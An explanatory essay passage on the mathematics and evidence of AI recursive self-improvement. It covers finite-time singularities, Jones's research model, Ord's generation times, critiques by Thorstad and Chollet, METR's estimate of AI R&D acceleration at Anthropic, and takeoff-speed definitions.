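The left side is the speed at which A grows. Here k sets the overall pace and is unrelated to neutrons. The exponent r is an elasticity, so when A rises by 1 percent, that speed rises by about r percent.

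To solve the equation, move everything that involves A to one side, which gives A^(−r) dA = k dt, and integrate. If A starts at 1, the result is:

A = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

When r = 1, this formula does not apply, and the solution is the exponential A = e^(kt). The table uses k = 1 per year.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
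| 1.99 years | 3.98 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

With r = 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 41 percent longer than the one before. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 29 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into two years, which is called a finite-time singularity.

Even if r is above 1, the explosion may be far off. The singularity comes after 1/((r − 1)k) years, which for k = 1 is 10 years if r is 1.1 and 100 years if r is 1.01. During the first decade, growth with r = 1.01 is hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth.

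Nobody expects a real quantity to reach infinity, so the equation has to fail at some point before the singularity. Thorstad gives the example of Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, who in 1960 fitted a curve of this kind to the world's population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. The curve fitted the past well, but population growth slowed, and near the end of 2026 the population is a little over 8 billion. Such an equation can still describe part of the growth correctly, but it must fail by the date of the singularity and may fail earlier.

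### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that gives r a meaning:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is.
- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
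- β (beta), which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1. Technology then grows more slowly than an exponential, and an explosion is impossible.

Matters change when AI supplies the research labour. Suppose that AI can do research as well as a person, and let A stand for how efficiently it uses computing power. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers. The number of researchers is therefore L = C × A, where C is the computing power available. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

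dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3. Each time A doubles, harder ideas cut the percentage growth rate by 19 percent, but twice as many researchers raise it by 41 percent. The growth rate ends up 15 percent higher, and r is 1.2. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.7 and growth gradually slows. (Estimating the real r from data is a matter of measurement.)

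In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that models like this aren't really about intelligence. A is efficiency, so a thousandfold rise in A gives a thousand times as many researchers, none of them any cleverer. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, but he notes that somebody still has to model an actual intelligence explosion.

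### Ord on growth without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is only a consequence of using a power of A. In the general case the speed of improvement is some function f(A), and climbing a small distance dA takes dA/f(A) of time. Adding up those times gives the total time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

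A singularity occurs only if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. (He also assumes that f(A) stays above zero, so that progress never stops.)

The function A × log(A) fails the condition. It makes A grow faster than any exponential, but A would take infinite time to reach infinity. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four.

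AI research might behave like this if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from each other. Ray Kurzweil preferred this form for a similar reason, and because he found it hard to see how a finite world could hold infinite knowledge. Ord doesn't put much weight on the function, since even a little duplicated work or growing difficulty would bring growth back down to exponential or below.

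Ord's more important argument is that feedback takes time, because developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with its successor. An equation like dA/dt = kA^r leaves out this delay. It treats feedback as continuous, as if every tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next one. Ord compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone.

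He calls the length of one round the "generation time". If it has a minimum, however short, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of rounds fit into a finite period and each adds a finite amount. For example, if dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, continuous feedback makes A infinite after one year. If each round instead takes a year and adds A², A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over four years, but never becomes infinite.

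A singularity is possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter. If they last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on, even infinitely many rounds fit within two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2.

| Round | Length, if rounds halve | Time at the end, if rounds halve | Time at the end, if every round takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.5 years | 2 years |
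| 3 | 3 months | 1.75 years | 3 years |
| 10 | 17 hours | 1.998 years | 10 years |
| 20 | 1 minute | 1.999998 years | 20 years |

If each round doubles A, one-year rounds multiply it by 4 in two years, while rounds that start at one year and halve in length each time take it past every limit in the same period. Adding one unit per round would also be enough, since infinitely many of these shrinking rounds fit into the two years. Ord proves that a singularity requires both that the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and that A grows without limit. If the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, they shrink towards zero but still add up to an infinite time, so there is no singularity however much each round achieves.

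In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process in which each round of improvement takes half as long as the one before. If artificial researchers take two years to double the speed of computers and then run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so the whole series of doublings fits within four years.

The table suggests why this can't go on for long. By the 20th round, developing a new generation of AI would have to take one minute. Ord notes that some loops are already very short. An AI can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but those gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same. Developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

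Ord thinks a plausible path has four phases:

1. Human researchers produce exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth speeds up.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. Capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

Growth without a singularity could still be overwhelming. If each round doubled A, and the rounds shrank to three weeks and stayed there, A would grow more than 65,000-fold every year. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, society would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

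Accelerating growth is also poor evidence that a singularity is coming. If a measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year, but it would never reach infinity. An observer couldn't be sure from measuring r over a short period either, because r might change later. Ord therefore suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times.

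He also warns that a measure can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If an AI's reliability on some kind of task rose only from 99.9 percent to 100 percent, its average time between failures would become infinite. METR's time horizon is somewhat like this, since an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, not infinite intelligence.

### Thorstad on shrinking gains

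David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such growth to last. He thinks an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to doubt this one.

He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The difficulty lies in the problems that remain, so replacing human researchers with artificial ones doesn't remove it.

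This is true, but Jones's model already includes it as β. An explosion depends on whether the number of anglers grows fast enough to make up for the scarcer fish, and in an AI research loop, unlike drug research, every catch adds more anglers. Thorstad accepts that many arguments for an explosion include falling research productivity. His better point is that even a modest decline becomes large when it compounds over many rounds. The growth equation assumes that r stays the same throughout, and there is no evidence for that.

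He makes a similar criticism of Chalmers's example. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his success is one data point from the most favourable moment. It also does not show that intelligence was what mattered, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer. The example does little to support the proportionality thesis, which has to hold over many generations of machines.

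Bottlenecks also limit acceleration. As with a project divided among many agents, if a tenth of the work stays as slow as before, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. This is a strong reason to expect a minimum generation time, and therefore no singularity, but it still allows the tenfold acceleration that Ord considers dangerous. Thorstad argues against the stronger hypothesis that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

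He also argues, in line with Altman's logarithmic rule, that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources devoted to it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

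This depends partly on the choice of scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic in a player's odds of winning, so a steady gain of 50 Elo points a year improves a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about a third every year, which is exponential growth. For an intelligence explosion, the useful measure is how much each gain speeds up the next round of AI research, which chess ratings don't show.

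### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the intelligence explosion altogether in a 2017 essay, whose summary Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argues that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and that most of human intelligence is outside the brain. He thinks people's surroundings at present limit them more than their brains do, so a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more.

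Mind Matters (2018) quotes Chollet's observation that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than itself. This supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. No single brain has designed a modern computer chip from nothing either, but companies make them. An AI project could run thousands of copies of a model that has already learned from much of what people have written, so it wouldn't be limited to what one person can do in a lifetime. If most thinking is done collectively by a civilisation, as Chollet believes, an intelligence explosion requires something more like an artificial research community than a lone genius.

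Chollet makes a stronger argument in an AI Podcast Clips interview, *François Chollet*. He accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but thinks it usually doesn't explode because no system exists in isolation. Improving one part makes another the bottleneck. For AI, those parts would include experiments, chip factories and electricity, which don't speed up just because the software gets better.

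Yudkowsky's partial answer, in his 2013 paper, is that people couldn't use the gains from farming, science and computers to improve their own brains, so human progress had one bottleneck that AI developers can remove. This doesn't show that an AI would escape the other bottlenecks.

### Salvaggio on what the "self" is

Others appeal to AI's track record. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, wrote that sixty years after Good, no system had shown sustained self-improvement without people, and that experiments gave modest gains for a round or two and then levelled off. The reaction in Fermi's pile also levelled off every time his team moved the rod, until the last time. If AI has to reach some threshold of research ability before the gains sustain themselves, its record below that threshold is weak evidence about what happens above it. But nobody knows whether there is such a threshold,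 and no amount of waiting could refute the claim that AI has not reached it yet.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asked what the "self" refers to. Salvaggio was writing in November 2026, when AI was producing much of the code at the companies that develop it. Training on answers that a computer can check has improved models' code, but that doesn't imply that models will get better at everything else AI research requires, such as choosing a question worth asking.

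He describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers, and the researchers who had written those papers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they did the research itself badly. They carried on with approaches that had obviously failed when they should have started again. Like Ord, Salvaggio uses the image of a microphone next to a loudspeaker, but he emphasizes the noise rather than the steps in volume. Many copies of one model, working only from their own output, may converge on the same ideas and repeat them.

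The study tested the models of mid-2026, so its results may not hold for later ones. People can also supply whatever the models lack. Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement includes cases in which humans still do almost all the work, so the "self" could be a whole company, including its staff, models and computers. Such a loop can still accelerate, but each cycle takes at least as long as its slowest necessary human step.

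Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, make Salvaggio's question more precise. They separate an AI agent into a model and a "harness", which is the memory, tools and other software around the model. The agent works in an environment that sets its tasks. They distinguish the model, harness and environment from the "improver", which is whatever proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. A system can get better at its tasks for many rounds while the improver stays the same. They reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for cases in which the improver gets better too.

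If the improver never changes, r is 0 in the growth equation, and capability rises by the same amount each year, or by less if ideas get harder to find. An AI could become a better programmer with every release and still follow this path indefinitely. To raise r, it has to get better at the work of improving AI, including the parts that no computer can yet grade.

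## Measuring whether AI speeds up its own development

Researchers can't observe r, the exponent that decides whether AI progress accelerates, so they estimate it from how much effort past improvements took, how much work AI now saves, and how fast models are improving. By late 2026, models at one leading company were probably improving about twice as fast as before. It is harder to tell how much of that speedup comes from AI, and whether it would continue if the company stopped adding computers.

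### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three ways AI can help produce better AI. It can improve software (including training methods and data), design better chips, and, with robots, build more chip factories.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
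|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model | 50% | 1 trillion times |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | 65% | 1 million times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth |

The percentages assume that AI already does all the work in the loop and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots, whereas software researchers run out of easy ideas.

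The loops also reinforce each other. Forethought estimates a 75 percent chance of acceleration from software and chip technology together, and a 90 percent chance from all three loops. So if the software loop is weak, an explosion could still happen, but it would take longer because it would depend on factories.

Estimates of the possible gains are guesses about physical limits. For software, Forethought assumes that the first AI as good as top human experts will take 10^29 calculations to train, about 100,000 times as many as a person's brain uses in learning. It guesses that software could then become 10 million times as efficient as the brain. Together, these would make a trillionfold gain, equal to about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

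### What a doubling of research buys

The software loop depends on the return to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. In Jones's equation, this return is r, or λ/β. If r is above 1, progress speeds up once AI does the research.

Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated returns of between 0.8 and 3.5 for several kinds of software. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later adjusted for factors including AI progress that doesn't show up as efficiency, and estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

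That range covers almost every possible future. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes three months, that the return stays constant and that researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

| Return | Length of each doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a trillionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times the one before | About 4,500 years | Never, in practice |
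| 1.0 | The same as the one before | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter than the one before | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter than the one before | 7.6 months | 7.6 months |

The last row can't be right as it stands, because it leaves no time to train new models. But even a return of 1.2 would compress ten years of steady progress into a little over two, if nothing else slowed it down.

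The historical data behind all these estimates come from a period when companies were adding computers for experiments while hiring researchers, so it is hard to tell what the researchers would have achieved without the extra computers. An AI workforce that grows faster than its supply of chips might do much worse than the historical data suggest.

### Multiplying along a loop

The most careful attempt to put numbers on the whole process is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their basic model has two loops. Past discoveries affect how easy the next ones are, and better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it to find more algorithms. The strength of both together is:

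total elasticity = a + (b × c)

- a is the percentage change in the speed of algorithmic progress when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent, through past discoveries alone. It is usually below 1, because ideas get harder to find.
- b is the percentage by which that speed rises when AI capability rises by 1 percent.
- c is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent.

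The elasticities b and c have to be multiplied because the output of one link is the input to the next. If c is 2 and b is 0.25, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, which speeds up research by 0.5 percent. If either elasticity is zero, the loop has no effect. The effects of separate loops add up, so if a is 0.4, the total is 0.4 + 0.5, or 0.9.

If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or computers. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It may not last, because the elasticities can fall as easy gains run out or something becomes scarce. They also describe slower loops through the economy, in which better AI earns money that buys more chips and data, but they left these out of their calculation.

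### The 15 percent threshold

To test the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch's data, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so each point takes roughly 15 percent more effective compute. The researchers set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year. At that return, gaining a point through better algorithms takes roughly 15 percent more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if each new point makes AI useful enough to supply that extra effort.

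They estimated that AI had been supplying about 9 percent for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers at all. One well-known study found that it slowed them down. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude multiplied their productivity by about four, which is what 16 increases of 9 percent compound to. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to multiply research effort by about 12 (e^(16/6.5)).

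The 9 percent is probably too high as an average for that period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and speeding up people's tasks doesn't speed up research by as much. But they expect the latest points to have been worth more than the earlier ones, which an average doesn't show.

The 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain. It depends on the estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times. With that figure, the return to research is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. The threshold could also be higher than 15 percent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing ninefold a year instead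 of threefold, the return is 0.5 and the threshold is about 31 percent.

The September result of "not yet" is a reasonable best guess, but using a different published estimate of algorithmic progress can reverse it.

### Fast progress on a narrow front

Even if AI speeds up its own development, it might not improve faster at most of the things people want from it. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI development, so AI could become superhuman at making training code run faster, and use that ability to improve itself, while remaining mediocre at running a business.

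They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future. It would probably also include mathematics and other software, where a computer can check the answers. It might spread further if, for example, an AI optimising benchmarks found a way for models to learn new jobs from very little data.

Even the narrow loop can stop early. Suppose training a model needs two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one. If it makes that process a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further improvements hardly matter. Some algorithms are also near their limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's computing power can get only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call a speedup that ends this way a "growth spurt", and in its early months it would look just like the start of an explosion.

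### Lines of code and opinions

Code is the easiest sign of AI's help to measure. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's total output would have more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the one about quality is easy to doubt because AI can write a lot of unnecessary code.

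Surveys are no better. Technical workers surveyed by METR put the gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and people's poor judgment of how much AI helps them.

Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of its human researchers. Models from 2025 won half of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. This measure is more relevant than a count of lines of code, but it doesn't show how much faster the research went.

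### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The alternative is to measure the speed of progress and then try to explain it. METR did this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the closest look any outsider has had at the question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, were at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

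They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and found no obvious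 bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR writes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure, the number most relevant to the feedback loop.

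In August Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

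The result was also higher than some well-informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Other explanations for the same curve

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), thinks METR may be seeing the late arrival of an earlier speedup. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. Nobody credited that speedup to AI's help with research, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also about doubled. If AI research assistants had caused a second speedup, the leading models should now be improving four times as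 fast as before 2024, but they aren't.

This is a serious objection, and it would help explain why METR's figure drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It doesn't explain why METR, which saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning, still gave most of the credit to AI. The evidence that might answer the objection was presumably redacted.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart on LessWrong and found that a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, fits the data quite well if progress also became 1.63 times as fast. Part of the apparent doubling could then be a one-time gain from a bigger model.

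A third objection concerns the computers used for experiments rather than for training the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy them more computers. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. To double progress through labour alone, AI would have to multiply labour by 3.5. If compute for experiments doubles as well, doubling labour is enough. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half.

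In this account, AI is still the reason for buying the extra computers, so the disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. It still matters for policy, because if Tadepalli is right, a government could slow the loop by restricting compute for research.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different kind of measurement, the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what AI can do comes from this one process, and he wants developers to use pretraining loss as a shared basis for safety standards.

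*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A loss curve normally flattens because each further reduction takes a larger increase in computing power, so a sudden steepening is remarkable.

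AI may not have caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation that fits the dates. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period, in about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, human research that had been held up by the pretraining problem took effect all at once, and the curve should flatten again soon.

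Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve in December and noted another limitation of loss, which is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. The Epoch index also shows no sudden change like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A sevenfold change in the slope of one measure is therefore no reason to think that AI in general is improving seven times as fast.

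### Whether the autumn data change the September result

The loss record barely affects the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, because it doesn't show what caused the progress or how much more useful each capability gain makes AI. METR's assessment affects the calculation more, but less than a doubling of speed might suggest. The condition set by Cunningham and colleagues assumes that the number of people and computers stays constant, whereas Anthropic was adding both while the speed of its progress doubled.

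Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's result to estimate how much help researchers must be getting. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research in turn needs experiments as well as labour. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra settles on a factor of about ten, compared with the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report.

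A 12-fold gain over 16 points would just meet the September threshold. But the models that produce this gain are better than Opus 4.8, so it should be spread over more points. dprkay estimates from METR's chart that the recent trend is about 29 points a year. If the newest internal models are 14 points ahead of Opus 4.8, or about half a year of progress at that rate, the 12-fold gain is spread over 30 points and comes to about 9 percent a point, the same as in September.

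This is very rough, because a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on Epoch's and the 12 is an informal self-report. The 12 also refers to labour, which is only part of research effort, and correcting for this would lower the percentage. AI is helping far more than it was, but it is also much more capable, and the help per point has not obviously risen. The new data therefore give no good reason to think the loop has crossed the threshold, though they make the help much harder to dismiss.

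Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a stronger conclusion from the evidence. He thinks a moderate rise in capability has recently brought a large rise in research labour, a much stronger link than he had believed. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner and thinks an explosion is more likely to follow it, though "far from inevitable".

### Whether labour can replace computers

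Davidson is least sure about the link between labour and results. AI researchers mostly test ideas by training models. One estimate is that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million AI systems doing research on the same shared computers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. In this table, compute stays fixed while labour grows, and the two start out equally important.

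| Increase in labour | Labour can replace compute fully | Partly | Poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.5 times the progress | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 50.5 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 2 times |

Cotra uses the assumption in the middle column. In the last column, research effort is the harmonic mean of labour and compute, so extra intelligence can at most double the pace.

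Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on leading AI companies to try to find out which column is right. They found that labour can replace compute in one version of their model but not in another. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Davidson argues that METR's result rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck, since more labour has already brought a roughly twofold speed-up. That would be convincing if compute for experiments had grown no faster than before. If Anthropic expanded that compute as AI's help increased, as Tadepalli assumes, the speed-up shows little about what more labour could do alone. Davidson thinks a bottleneck that starts to slow progress somewhat later was always more plausible, and the new data don't count against it.

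Some algorithms may also be useful only at large scale, in which case an AI that searched for better methods on a fixed stock of chips would run out of ones it could use. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress was a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit big computers because they kept getting bigger computers, and might find others if their computing power were fixed.

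There is some direct evidence that agents run out of ideas before they have spent their budget. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, according to interviews with people who had worked on the same problem. The agents found their first improvements for less, but made hardly any more progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' cost figures come from a single run, and later models may do better.

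Much of the remaining work is also messy. Ramez Naam's comparison of METR's time horizons with OpenAI's internal figures suggests that agents do such work reliably only when the tasks are short. People have to check the longer tasks, so human attention can become the bottleneck even when chips are plentiful.

### Measurements that would settle it

AI companies already hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. The spending figures would help answer the bottleneck question, but Cunningham and colleagues have found no public data on how much companies spend on running agents for research.

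Companies could also run experiments, and the cleanest would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their results. That is expensive, but AI agents could replace some of the people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would have to be precise, because doubling the staff alone gives 1.33 times the progress in the table's pessimistic column and 1.5 times in the optimistic one. Asking about ten times the staff would separate the two better, because progress would then be 1.8 times in the pessimistic column and 5.5 times in the optimistic one.

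The useful experiment for testing the loop itself is to give similar teams the same computers but different models. A one-point gap between the models on the Epoch index would be too small to detect, but a five-point gap might be large enough. On the September figures, the teams with the better model would have to get about twice as much research done, measured in working improvements rather than lines of code. A company could repeat the test with each new generation of models to see whether the ratio was rising.

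## Takeoff: how fast, how smoothly, and how forecasts have fared

Long before anyone could run experiments on the question, forecasters were arguing about how quickly AI would go from human level to far beyond it. They call this transition takeoff, after an aircraft, which gathers speed along a runway and then leaves the ground at a definite moment. The metaphor suggests a long stretch in which little seems to happen, followed by a sudden, drastic change.

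Engineers can calculate the speed at which an aircraft will lift off. In AI, the nearest equivalent to liftoff is the point at which AI's help with its own development becomes self-sustaining, and nobody can say in advance where that point is. There may be no such point. AI could become just as capable without one, as a car on a mountain road can get as high as a light aircraft without leaving the ground.

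### Three meanings of "fast"

A "fast" takeoff can mean that it takes little time, that it happens in a sudden jump, or that a single project pulls far ahead of the rest. These don't have to go together, though people often assume they do.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses Mount Everest to distinguish how long takeoff lasts from how sudden it is. The mountain's face is continuous, since no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but it is still steep. AI could likewise improve in small steps and still go from human level to superintelligence within a year. It could also make one big jump and then improve slowly for a decade.

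Whether one project pulls ahead depends on its lead as well as on the speed of takeoff. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its nearest rival when AI makes its research ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the company has made progress that would previously have taken 20 months. The gap will be smaller if the rival can copy the leader's methods or hire its staff.

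### Bostrom's classes and Christiano's test

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The speed determines how much people can do once takeoff has begun. They could set up new institutions over decades but could do almost nothing in a few hours. Most of the alarming forecasts of 2026 describe only a moderate takeoff on this scale, lasting months or years.

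In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) argues that a fast takeoff could be less disruptive than a slow one, because a more intelligent AI would act with more care and skill. But this assumes that developers have given the AI the right goals, which is what people worried about takeoff doubt most.

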